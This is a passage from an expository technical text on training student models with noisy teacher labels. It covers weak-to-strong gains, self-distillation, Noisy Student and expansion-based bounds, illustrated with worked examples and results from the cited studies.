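*c*₁ is the average probability that the two models give the same answer when each draws its answer from its own probabilities. *c*₀ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as these two. For example, a teacher and student with accuracies of 80% and 75% on questions with two possible answers would agree on 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 82.5%, κ is (0.825 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.5.

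Goel and colleagues paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion. They ran each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used, for a total of 180 training runs, all with the confidence loss. Before training each student, they measured its similarity to the fine-tuned teacher. The student's accuracy rose more on tasks where the two were less similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and accuracy gain.

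Much of that correlation comes from differences in accuracy. A student that starts far behind its teacher has more to gain from training, and its answers are likely to differ more from the teacher's. After controlling for the gap in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, which was still statistically significant, but similarity accounted for only about 12% of the remaining variation. Nobody has yet shown that making a student less similar to its teacher, without changing its abilities, would increase the gain.

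Across the 180 runs, these were the average accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Same student trained on clean labels | 86.3% |
| Questions that the teacher or the clean-label student got right | 89.2% |

When the teacher was wrong and the clean-label student was right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it must have drawn on its own knowledge. When the teacher was right and the clean-label student was wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that students also learn things from a weak teacher that clean labels don't bring out. The 42.2% figure is less clear evidence, because retraining the clean-label student with small variations would probably also change some of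 its answers to these difficult questions, and with only two possible answers, changing a wrong answer makes it right.

### What unlabelled data can't settle

A company might hope to work out the best use of its teachers from their answers alone, given enough unlabelled messages. Li and Cai showed with an example that this can be impossible. Let *z* be a third property of a message, such as whether it asks about prices, coded as +1 or −1 and independent of *u* and *v*. The student sees *u* and *z* but not *v*. Two teachers give the scores

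*g*₁ = 2*u* + *z* + *v* and *g*₂ = −2*u* + *z* − *v*.

Their students learn 2*u* + *z* and −2*u* + *z*. Now suppose that the true score is either ½*u* + *v* or the exact opposite, −½*u* − *v*. The messages, the teachers' scores and the trained students are the same in both cases, but the errors are not:

| | Truth is ½*u* + *v* | Truth is −½*u* − *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
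| Squared error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Squared error of teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Squared error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight on teacher 1's labels | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Training a student on teacher 1 makes the scores worse if the truth is ½*u* + *v*, and better if the truth is the opposite. The best weights for mixing the teachers' labels also reverse between the two cases. The student's squared error is 2 with the best weights, 3 with the weights that suit the other case, and 2.25 with equal weights in either case. No method that uses only unlabelled data can guarantee an error below 2.25 in both cases, however many messages it has.

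The missing information is small, though. For a projection student *s* trained on teacher *g*, let *q* = *g* − *s* be the part of the labels that the student didn't learn. Then

gain = ‖*g*‖² − ‖*s*‖² − 2 × average of *f*(*x*)*q*(*x*).

The company can calculate both squared lengths from unlabelled messages. For teacher 1 they are 6 and 5, and *q* is *v*. The only unknown is the average of *f*(*x*)*q*(*x*), which is 1 or −1 depending on the truth, so the gain is −1 or 3.

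The company can estimate this average by obtaining the correct score for some messages and multiplying each score by *q*(*x*). In this example the product is always positive in one case and always negative in the other, so a single exact label would show which case holds. Real labels are noisy, and the number needed grows as the inverse square of the gain, as in the theory of random label noise. Choosing the best weights for *k* teachers requires estimating at most *k* − 1 unknown averages, however many features the student has. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, when all the teachers left the same quantity unknown, about 100 clean labels were enough to determine whether each teacher's student would improve, with a 10% chance of any mistake. When each teacher left a different quantity unknown, the number rose from 175 labels for two teachers to 749 for 256 teachers.

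These results apply to linear students with squared error, and all of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. Their theory also shows that a random sample of clean labels can miss rare kinds of input on which the teachers differ greatly.

### A good fit to the wrong labels

Scoring a student on its teacher's labels can reverse the true ranking. Lewis and Fu (2026), in *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation*, trained small vision models to predict which point in a video frame a person is looking at. They kept the student, the training method and 361,045 training examples fixed and used eleven different sources of labels. One source was InternVL3, a general model that answers questions about images. Another was a simple rule that almost always marked the face of a second person in the frame, whoever the first person was looking at. The error is the average distance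 from the labelled point, where the width and height of the frame both count as 1:

| Source of the training labels | Student's error on its own kind of label | Student's error on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Second person's face | 0.174 | 0.303 |
| InternVL3 | 0.172 | 0.325 |

InternVL3's student matches its teacher's labels more closely than the other two students match theirs, but it is the worst of the three when judged by human labels. A teacher's mistakes can be easier to learn than the correct answers, and a student that learns them will match its teacher's labels closely.

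Human annotations of ten clips, about 4,800 frames, were enough to avoid the bad teachers, placing the two specialist gaze models ahead of the other sources in 95% of random draws. The error in a source's labels also predicted how the resulting students ranked, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Under Li and Cai's theory this ranking can fail, but the sources here differed greatly in accuracy, with errors from 0.099 to 0.334. Lewis and Fu note that the check against annotated clips can't separate teachers of similar quality.

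The larger students trained on labels from Gaze-LLE, one of the specialist models, had an error of 0.187, compared with 0.196 for those trained on human labels. Under the projection formulas, which assume unlimited data, a teacher's labels can't produce a better student than clean labels. Lewis and Fu found that Gaze-LLE's labels were easier for students to fit but couldn't explain why.

Clean labels help less when they are used on the wrong examples. In one test, Lewis and Fu replaced about half of an object detector's labels with human ones, choosing those in which the detector was least confident. This left an error of 0.134 in the object labels, compared with 0.118 when the same number were replaced at random, so the detector's confidence was a worse guide to its mistakes than random selection.

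### Correcting the teacher instead of its labels

If a teacher's error follows a pattern, replacing a few wrong labels leaves the pattern in all the others. *Accelerating interatomic potential development through student-driven exploration and reliability-aware distillation* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares replacing a few labels with retraining the teacher. Its models predict the forces on atoms in a material, and its clean labels come from density functional theory, a computationally demanding quantum-mechanical calculation.

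In one experiment, a teacher was fine-tuned on ten crystal structures of aluminium oxide and then labelled those ten and 60 more for the student. When the 60 were also crystals, the student was nearly as accurate as one trained on 70 clean labels. But when they were liquid or disordered structures, unlike anything in the teacher's fine-tuning data, the student was clearly worse.

The researchers then calculated clean labels for ten of the 60 disordered structures and used them in two ways. When they added the labels directly to the student's training data, its average force error was about 7.5% higher than that of the student trained on 70 clean labels. When they instead added them to the teacher's training data and had the new teacher relabel all 70 structures, the gap fell to 0.2%. Retraining the teacher also improved its labels for the other 50 disordered structures. A student trained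 on only the 20 clean labels did worse, so the teacher's labels were still useful.

Developers often train several teachers and use their disagreement to decide which structures need a clean label. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of one pretrained model on the same ten crystals, with different random seeds. Even under the strictest of three limits on disagreement, 27.8% of the disordered structures that passed had large errors, compared with 0.67% of the crystals. The copies had learned from the same data and shared many mistakes, which comparing them can't reveal.

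The researchers instead trusted the teacher only on structures whose atomic surroundings resembled those in its training data. At first, only five disordered structures passed this test. After the researchers retrained the teacher on ten that had failed, many more passed, and the teacher's labels had large errors for about 6% of these. Students trained on the accepted labels were about as accurate as students trained on clean labels for the same structures.

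## Averaging over similar inputs: born-again networks and self-distillation

In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as its teacher and usually trains on the same inputs, yet it is often more accurate. Under the projection formulas, it would only copy its teacher. The student improves mainly because a model's prediction for one input depends partly on the labels of similar inputs, and a second round of training strengthens that dependence.

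### Born-again networks

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) described an early version of the method in *Born-Again Neural Networks*. They trained an image classifier on ordinary labels until it converged. They then trained a new network of the same design, starting from different random values, on the first network's soft labels for the same images. This student could teach a third network, and so on.

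They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs in 100 classes. These are the test errors on CIFAR-100 for four sizes of one architecture, DenseNet, together with two control experiments:

| Network | Teacher | Student | Control: shuffled soft labels | Control: weighted original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| Second | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.43% | 17.42% |
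| Third | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.84% | 17.16% |
| Largest | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.34% | 17.12% |

The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, where five of eight students beat their teachers and three did slightly worse. Two language models also improved, but only when the students trained on both the real text and the teacher's predictions.

The CIFAR teachers generally gave the correct label for every training image, so their hard labels would only have repeated the original ones. Any useful information had to be in the rest of the probabilities. In the first control, the researchers kept the teacher's top probability and shuffled the others among the remaining classes, so a picture of a cat might get 0.20 for "rabbit" instead of "fox". In the second control, the student trained on the original labels, with more weight on images where the teacher was more confident.

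On average, ordinary students reduced the error by 0.99 percentage points, students with shuffled labels by 0.38 and students with weighted labels by 0.11. This suggests that much of the benefit came from learning which classes an image resembles. However, some of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Two students of the smallest teacher had errors of 16.95% and 17.61%, although they differed only in their random starting values.

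Further generations brought small and inconsistent gains. Averaging the predictions of several generations helped more, bringing the error as low as 14.9%. But *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2020), a survey, cites later work in which such a group did no better than an equal number of networks trained from scratch. The extra gain therefore probably came from the ordinary benefit of averaging networks that make different errors.

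### Repeated shrinkage

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explained how retraining on a model's own predictions can help, using kernel ridge regression, a kernel method with a penalty on complicated functions. Any list of training labels is a sum of fixed patterns over the training set (the eigenvectors of the matrix of similarities between training inputs). Each pattern has a number *d*, its eigenvalue, which is large when similar inputs have similar values in that pattern. With a penalty of strength *c*, training multiplies each pattern in the labels by

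*d*/(*d* + *c*).

Self-distillation uses the shrunken labels as new targets, so the next round shrinks them again. The effect grows because each round multiplies the labels by a factor between 0 and 1, whereas repeating a projection would change nothing after the first round.

Suppose the truth is a pattern of size 1 with a factor of 0.9, and the label noise is a pattern of size 1 with a factor of 0.3. If the factors stay the same in every round, the results are:

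| Model | Truth kept | Noise kept | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| First student | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.044 |
| Second student | 0.73 | 0.027 | 0.074 |
| Third student | 0.66 | 0.008 | 0.118 |
| Ninth student | 0.35 | 0.000006 | 0.424 |

The first student loses most of the noise and a little of the signal. Little noise remains after that, so each further round mainly removes signal. The third student is already worse than the teacher, and with enough rounds the prediction approaches zero everywhere.

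A stronger penalty in a single round would not do as well here. If *c* is 1, the two factors correspond to *d* = 9 and *d* ≈ 0.43. The best single fit has *c* close to 2 and a squared error of about 0.064, compared with 0.044 for the first student. Raising *c* also shrinks the noise, but it loses more of the true signal than distillation does for the same reduction in noise.

In their own version, Mobahi and colleagues choose *c* again in each round to reach a fixed training error, so the factors change between rounds. Eventually the labels become so small that predicting zero everywhere is accurate enough, and the solution collapses to zero. This happened after four fits in their example, a curve fitted to 11 noisy points. They also ran more than ten rounds with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the original training labels fell from round to round, while test accuracy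 rose and then fell, as the theory predicts.

Even in linear regression, self-distillation doesn't always beat a well-chosen regularization penalty. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) proves that self-distillation does better when the label noise is large enough and the true coefficient vector lies mostly in the directions where the inputs vary most. The paper also constructs a case in which self-distillation brings no improvement at any noise level.

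### How similar inputs outvote a wrong label

The same shrinkage can correct flipped labels. Suppose the phone company has many messages from customers who mean to leave, and a random 40% of these messages have the wrong label. The messages are all equally similar to one another and unlike those from customers who are staying. The student can tell each message from the others, so it could memorise every label.

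Let "leaving" be 1 and "staying" be 0. The labels then consist of a group average, 0.6, and each message's deviation from it. The average is a pattern that all the messages share, so its eigenvalue grows with their number and training keeps almost all of it. The deviations have a small eigenvalue, and training keeps only a fraction *r* of them. The prediction for a message is therefore

(1 − *r*) × group average + *r* × its own label.

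If *r* is 0.3, the teacher gives a mislabelled message 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which is below one half and therefore still wrong. The student trains on these soft predictions and keeps only 0.3² = 0.09 of the original deviation, so its prediction for the same message is 0.91 × 0.6, or about 0.55. Its correctly labelled neighbours have outvoted its own label:

| Model | Prediction for a mislabelled message | Prediction for a correctly labelled one | Corrects every message if the flip rate is below |
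|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.72 | 28.6% |
| First student | 0.55 | 0.64 | 45.1% |
| Second student | 0.58 | 0.61 | 48.6% |

The student classifies the mislabelled messages correctly but becomes less confident about the correctly labelled ones. This requires soft labels, because rounding the teacher's predictions to hard labels would reproduce the labels it trained on, and the student would learn nothing new. A new message has no label of its own, so the teacher already gives it the group average of 0.6 and classifies it correctly. In this example, self-distillation therefore helps only with the messages that already have labels.

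The rule extends to any number of classes. The correct label's share of the group's labels must exceed each wrong label's share by more than *r*/(1 − *r*). This threshold is 0.43 for the teacher in this example and 0.10 for its first student. If training keeps only a fraction φ of the group pattern, the threshold rises to *r*/(φ − *r*). *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this condition for a teacher trained with cross-entropy, and it also applies to a student trained on that teacher's hard labels.

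Jeong and Chung (2024) showed in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* that self-distillation with cross-entropy averages labels in much the same way. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on their true classes, and they used a linear approximation of the formula for the network's probabilities. After a few rounds, mainly the patterns that separate the classes remain. But because different classes also resemble one another somewhat, a single pattern dominates after many rounds and accuracy falls.

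Das and Sanghavi gave an explicit range of flip rates for two equally common classes. They assumed that inputs in the same class have similarity *c* and that inputs in different classes have none. Let Λ be the penalty multiplied by the number of examples, and let *a* = (1 − *c*)/(4Λ). For *a* between 0.10 and 0.54 and unlimited data, the student is right on every input and the teacher repeats every flipped label if the flip rate *p* satisfies

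max[(1.08 − *a*)/2.08, (1 + *a*)/3.7] < *p* < 1 − 0.51(1 + *a*)²/(1 + 2*a*).

At *a* = 0.3, this range is from 37.5% to 46.1%. The true range is somewhat wider, because the proof allows for approximation errors. Below the range, the teacher corrects everything, and above it, neither model corrects anything.

### How much of the gain is denoising?

Das and Sanghavi also trained classifiers on image features from a fixed, pretrained network, after changing some of the labels. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy the student gained over its teacher. Caltech-256 contains photographs in 257 classes, and in the last column the researchers confused only related classes, such as sharks and rays:

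| Share of wrong labels | Caltech-256, random | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, related classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| 10% | 2.51 | 0.63 | 1.19 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 1.34 | 2.80 |
| 50% | 8.54 | 2.11 | 4.19 |

The gain grows with the amount of label noise and disappears when the labels are clean. Born-again networks did improve on clean labels, but the whole network was retrained, so the students could also learn different features.

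Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, tried to separate the effect of removing label noise from the effect of the extra information in soft labels. Their data are two overlapping clouds of points, some with flipped labels, and their teacher and student are linear classifiers with the best possible settings. Without label noise, one round of self-distillation improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points. With noise, hard labels often helped about as much as soft ones. Hard labels can help here because the teacher corrects only some of the flipped labels, whereas in the phone company example it corrected all of them or none.

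They found the largest gains with medium-sized datasets, and also found that too many rounds reduced accuracy. The calculation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which isn't rigorous, but simulations agreed with the results. The calculation is less informative about born-again networks because it covers only two classes, so a soft label can't show which of several wrong classes an input resembles.

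### Going beyond the student's prediction

As the flip rate approaches one half, the correct label's lead becomes too small for one round of training to correct anything. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, proved this for a student trained only on a teacher's hard labels for new inputs, under the same assumptions about similarity as Das and Sanghavi. For every flip rate between some threshold and one half, the student repeats all the teacher's mistakes. But they also proved that at any flip rate below one half, a suitable combination of the two models' outputs is right on every input:

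(1 − ξ) × teacher's label + ξ × student's prediction.

When ξ is above 1, the combination extrapolates, moving past the student's prediction in the direction away from the teacher's label. In the phone company example with hard labels, the student's predictions are 0.42 for mislabelled messages and 0.72 for the others. With ξ = 1.5, these become

−0.5 × 0 + 1.5 × 0.42 = 0.63 and −0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.72 = 0.58,

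so all the messages are now on the right side of one half. The student still gives a message's own label a weight of 0.3, and extrapolating subtracts it. At ξ = 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, the own label cancels exactly and every message gets the group average of 0.6. If ξ is 2, the correctly labelled messages drop to 0.44 and become wrong. At a flip rate of 49%, only values between about 1.40 and 1.46 correct everything.

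Choosing ξ requires some clean labels because, as in Li and Cai's example, unlabelled data can't show whether the teacher or the student is closer to the truth. For regression, Dang and colleagues proved that a small set of clean labels is enough to estimate ξ without retraining either model.

Das and Sanghavi had earlier extrapolated the training labels instead of the final predictions. With half of the Caltech-256 labels wrong, a student trained only on the teacher's predictions gained 8.5 percentage points over its teacher. A student trained on 1.5 times those predictions minus 0.5 times the original labels gained 10.0 points.

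Part of such gains may come from a poorly chosen penalty. In one experiment, Dang and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths on CIFAR-100 with 20% of labels moved to related classes. The best teacher reached 57.7%, the best student 57.3% and the best combination 59.0%. Self-distillation alone was therefore no better than tuning the teacher, although at most of the weaker penalties the student beat its own teacher by up to about three points. The best combination had a ξ of −17.8, so it moved away from the student, which at that penalty had shrunk the labels far too much and scored only 47.3%.

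### Keeping two candidate labels

When a teacher's top answer is a flipped label, its second most probable label is often the correct one. Jeong and Chung also studied a method that trains the student on the teacher's top two labels, each weighted one half.

Suppose that among pictures of sharks, 38% have the label "shark", 32% "ray" and 30% "trout", and that *r* is again 0.3. For a shark labelled "ray", the teacher's scores are

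shark: 0.7 × 0.38 ≈ 0.27

ray: 0.7 × 0.32 + 0.3 ≈ 0.52

trout: 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21.

The top two classes are "ray" and "shark" for a shark labelled "ray", "trout" and "shark" for one labelled "trout", and "shark" and "ray" for one labelled correctly. So "shark" is a candidate for every picture, while the wrong candidate varies. The new targets average 0.50 for shark, 0.35 for ray and 0.15 for trout across the group, and a student trained on them predicts "shark" every time. An ordinary first student would still misclassify the sharks labelled "ray", with scores of about 0.35 for shark and 0.38 for ray.

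By Xia and colleagues' theorem, the method works if the correct label within each class is even slightly more common than any single wrong label. This is also the first premise of the averaging argument. The wrong candidates must also vary. With only two classes, both labels are always candidates, so the targets contain no information. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation*, a later version of their paper, Jeong and Chung (2025) found that one round with two candidates matched or beat many ordinary rounds, especially when the labels were very noisy.

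Xia and colleagues applied the idea to labels from a language model. They asked GPT-3.5 to list every label that might fit a text, then trained a small model, RoBERTa, to pick the correct one. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by topic, GPT-3.5's single answer was correct 71% of the time, while its list, which averaged 1.7 labels, included the correct label 89% of the time. The different answers from 40 samples included the correct label 84% of the time, so asking for alternatives worked better than asking repeatedly.

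The student trained on these lists reached 87.8% accuracy on test questions, compared with 81.0% for one trained on single answers and 97.8% for one trained on human labels. Across all six tasks, the lists raised average accuracy over single answers by about 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 had to choose from its own lists, its accuracy hardly improved, so the student's advantage seems to come from comparing many texts.

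However, weighting the candidates equally, as in the theorem, explains little of this improvement. With equal weights, the student scored 82.5% on TREC and 71.4% on a set of banking questions, below the 72.4% from single answers. Most of the improvement came from repeatedly adjusting the weights to the student's own predictions and from setting aside texts where the student's top answer wasn't among the candidates.

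### When similar inputs share the wrong label

All of these methods rely on similar inputs having mostly correct labels, or at least on the correct label being the most common. Dang and colleagues proved that when more than half the labels in each of two classes are wrong, a strong enough penalty leaves both a student and that student's own student with 0% accuracy, losing even the answers the original teacher had right. Extrapolating from the first student past the second can reach 100% accuracy by reversing every answer, but the company couldn't know to do this without clean labels.

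If the teacher labels every message in Swiss German as "staying", all dialect messages from customers who mean to leave get the same wrong label, so their group average is also that label. Because no label deviates from the average, shrinkage has no deviation to remove and extrapolation has none to amplify, and the student learns the mistake from all the similar messages.

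## New data and added noise: Noisy Student and pseudo-label correction

If a teacher mislabels every message in Swiss German, retraining on the same messages repeats the mistake. New inputs can help if they link the mislabelled messages to correctly labelled ones. Noisy Student, a method for classifying images, adds new images and randomly distorts them while the student trains. Xie, Luong and colleagues used it to raise the record accuracy on ImageNet from 86.4% to 88.4% (*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, 2019).

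### How Noisy Student works

The method has five steps:

1. Train a teacher on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs.
2. Collect unlabelled photographs. The researchers used about 300 million from JFT, an internal Google collection, many of which belong to no ImageNet class.
3. Keep the photographs that a network trained on ImageNet classifies with a confidence above 0.3, up to 130,000 per class, and duplicate some where a class has too few. This left 130 million images, 81 million of them distinct, for the teacher to label.
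4. Train a student at least as large as the teacher on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together, with added noise.
5. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

Some of the noise comes from augmentation, which changes the image, for example by rotating it or altering its colours. The rest comes from dropout and from *stochastic depth*, which skips random layers of the network. The teacher labels undistorted images with its own noise switched off. The student then has to reproduce those labels from distorted images, with parts of its own network missing.

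Without noise, a student of the same size could match the teacher's soft labels exactly by becoming a copy of it, and training would then have nothing left to change. To test whether noise matters, the researchers removed it for the pseudo-labelled images only. Teacher and student had the same architecture, and the two columns used different kinds of augmentation, so the comparison is within each column:

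| Model | 1.3 million unlabelled images | 130 million unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Student with all the noise | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Student without augmentation | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Student without any of the noise | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Student with all the noise, taught by a noisy teacher | 83.7% | 84.4% |

With the smaller set of images, a student trained without noise gained nothing. With the larger set, it still gained 0.3 percentage points, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the randomness of training. Adding noise to the teacher reduced the gain because it made the labels worse.

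The largest network, EfficientNet-L2, went through three rounds and reached 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4%. The last round also used more pseudo-labelled images per labelled one, so a better teacher may not explain all of the final step. These are the results with and without Noisy Student:

| Test | Trained on ImageNet only | With Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because models fail on them, accuracy | 49.6% | 83.7% |
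| ImageNet-C, images with fog, blur and similar damage, accuracy | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-P, how often small changes alter the answer, relative to AlexNet | 27.2% | 14.2% |

Both networks trained with augmentation, so augmentation alone can't explain the gains on the damaged images.

### How much of the gain is correction?

A student that beats its teacher in these experiments may not have corrected many labels, because part of the improvement comes from the student's larger size. A teacher with 77.3% accuracy produced a larger student with 79.5%, but the larger network already reached 79.2% when trained on ImageNet's labels alone. With a teacher of its own size, it reached 79.9%. Using the 88.4% model as the teacher added another 0.5 to 1.6 points for students of various sizes, so the quality of the labels also mattered.

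The clean labels also stay in the training mix, and they turn out to be essential. For the smallest network, the accuracies were:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean labels only | 77.3% |
| Pseudo-labels only | 72.6% |
| Pseudo-labels, then clean labels | 77.5% |
| Both together | 77.9% |

A student trained only on pseudo-labels was 4.7 points worse than one trained on clean labels. Xie and colleagues think this is because the JFT photographs are so different from ImageNet's. Clean labels train the student on the kinds of images and classes it will be tested on, and they include some examples where it is penalized for copying the teacher's mistakes. There are about 100 pseudo-labelled images for every labelled one, but the researchers kept the ratio in each training step at or below 28 to 1, so the student saw each labelled image far more often than each pseudo-labelled one.

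All of these accuracies were measured on ImageNet images, so they don't measure how many of the teacher's wrong labels on JFT the student corrected. The theory is more informative about that.

### Scattered errors and solid blocks

Suppose 12 messages, all from customers who mean to leave, form a ring in which each message is a slight rewording of the two beside it. The teacher labels nine "leaving" and three "staying". Training adds a penalty of 1 for each message the student labels differently from the teacher, and 1 for each pair of neighbours the student labels differently from each other. Augmentation has a similar effect to the penalty on neighbours, because it trains the student to give the same answer to different versions of one input.

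If the three errors are far apart, copying one of them puts the student in conflict with both neighbours, at a cost of 2. Correcting it costs only 1. If the errors are side by side, only the two ends of the block touch a correctly labelled message, so copying all three costs 2 and correcting them costs 3:

| Position of the three errors | Penalty for copying | Penalty for correcting | What the student does |
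|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 6 | 3 | Corrects all three |
| In one block | 2 | 3 | Copies all three |
| In one block, each also linked to a correctly labelled message elsewhere | 5 | 3 | Corrects all three |

The teacher is 75% accurate in every row. Messages in Swiss German might form such a block. Rewording them in dialect would only link them to one another, but translating them into standard German would create the links in the last row. The choice of augmentation therefore determines which systematic errors a student can correct.

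Augmentation can also link inputs that shouldn't have the same label. If it deletes company names, "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt" and "I want to switch from Salt to Swisscom" become the same message, although one customer is leaving Swisscom and the other is joining.

### Expansion

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turned this idea into a theorem. They call two inputs neighbours if augmentation and a small further change can make them coincide. A class has *expansion* by a factor *c* if every sufficiently small set *V* of its inputs has a neighbourhood *N*(*V*) at least *c* times as large:

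P(*N*(*V*)) ≥ min(*c* P(*V*), 1).

The neighbourhood includes *V* itself. For the three wrong labels in the ring, the neighbourhood contains nine messages when the labels are scattered and five when they form a block, so the factors are 9/3 = 3 and 5/3 ≈ 1.7.

The theorem requires the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of each class and *c* to be above 3. It concerns a student that minimises a weighted sum of its disagreement with the teacher and its inconsistency between versions of an input. Such a student satisfies

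student's error ≤ [2/(*c* − 1)] × teacher's error + [2*c*/(*c* − 1)] × μ,

where μ is a limit on the share of inputs whose true class augmentation can change. If *c* is 6, μ is 0.5% and the teacher is wrong on 12% of each class, the student is wrong on at most 0.4 × 12% + 2.4 × 0.5% = 6%.

The proof uses the same comparison as the ring. If the teacher and student are both wrong on many inputs, expansion gives those inputs an even larger number of correctly labelled neighbours. A student that answers consistently must be wrong on those neighbours too, so it disagrees with the teacher there. It would have fitted the labels better by correcting the original mistakes. More aggressive augmentation raises *c* by enlarging the neighbourhoods, as long as it doesn't change the true class.

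Expansion has to hold for all the images that could occur, since the images in a real training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues checked whether expansion is plausible using BigGAN, a network that generates images. For typical misclassified images, they searched everything BigGAN could generate and found correctly classified neighbours close by. The nearest images in a set of 100,000 generated ones were much further away. The search makes expansion plausible for photographs but doesn't measure *c* for every possible set of mistakes.

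### A bound that researchers can check

The theorem assumes a student whose answer survives every allowed change to an input, and few real networks are that stable. Lang and colleagues proved a bound that also has a version for students that usually agree with themselves on most neighbours. They measure *robustness* at an input *x* by the probability that the student *f* gives a random neighbour a different answer:

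*r*(*f*, *x*) = P(*f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) | *x*′ is a neighbour of *x*).

For one true class, let α be the teacher's error rate, *D* the share of inputs on which student and teacher disagree, and ρ the share on which the student isn't robust. In their simpler version, an input counts as robust only if *r* is zero. Expansion now runs from the correctly labelled inputs to the wrongly labelled ones: if a large enough set contains a share *u* of the correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours must include more than a share *cu* of the wrongly labelled ones. This makes *c* at most 1. If the student also fits the labels well enough and is robust on enough inputs, then

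student's error ≤ *D* + [2α/(1 − 2α)]ρ + α(1 − 3*c*/2).

Without expansion or any failures of robustness, this limit is *D* + α, which means only that the student's error can't exceed the teacher's error plus their disagreement. Expansion lowers the limit. If α is 20%, *D* is 20%, ρ is 3% and *c* is 0.9, the limit is 20% + 2% − 7% = 15%, which is below the teacher's 20%, so the student must have corrected some labels. The bound is loose, though. Even a perfect student, which disagrees with the teacher on exactly α of the inputs, has a limit of α(2 − 3*c*/2), and this is below α only when *c* is above two thirds.

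Here, unlike with the ring's penalties, only the sets that the student's kind of model can produce have to expand, so two students can respond differently to the same labels. Lang and colleagues used a very simple teacher that labelled a film review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if it contained "horrible" more often. A student that only counts words could learn this rule exactly and would correct none of the teacher's errors. Their student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents the meaning of a text, and it couldn't reproduce the rule perfectly.

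They defined neighbours as paraphrases and used language models to write them. GPT-4, for example, paraphrased sentences so that they contained the word that led to the correct label. The researchers then estimated *c* and used a tighter version of the bound to predict the student's error:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated expansion, *c* | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
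| Student's disagreement with the teacher | 12% | 29% |
| Predicted limit on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected many labels on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones, as the bound had suggested. This result comes from one student on one dataset. Finding the set with the worst expansion is computationally intractable, so the researchers trained students on many random samples and took the lowest expansion they found, which may have missed a lower one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) later applied the bound to cell nuclei in brain images. The bound held but was loose, with a limit of 32% and an actual error of 17%, which was below the teacher's.

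### Confirmation bias

The usual objection to self-training is that a model trained on its own mistakes becomes more confident in them. Suppose a network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.6. If that class becomes a hard label for the next round, training pushes its probability towards 1, and the network then predicts the same wrong label with more confidence. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls this overfitting to the network's own wrong labels *confirmation bias*.

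In their basic method, one network is both teacher and student. It relabels the unlabelled images after each pass through the data, and an extra loss term pushes each prediction towards a single class. On CIFAR-10, the network's certainty about its wrong answers rose sharply during training. The researchers tried two remedies. *Mixup* trains the network on averages of two images and of their labels, which makes it less confident. The other remedy puts at least 16 images with clean labels in every batch of 100. With only 500 labelled images in the whole dataset, a batch would otherwise contain about one. These are the error rates:

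| Method | 500 clean labels | 4,000 clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 clean labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Networks trained only on the clean labels had error rates of about 44% with 500 labels and 19% with 4,000, measured on separate test images. The basic method therefore helped considerably with 4,000 clean labels but seems to have done harm with 500. How well the remedies worked also depended on the architecture. With 500 labels and both remedies, another network still had an error rate of 29.5%, which fell to 10.9% after the researchers added dropout and more augmentation.

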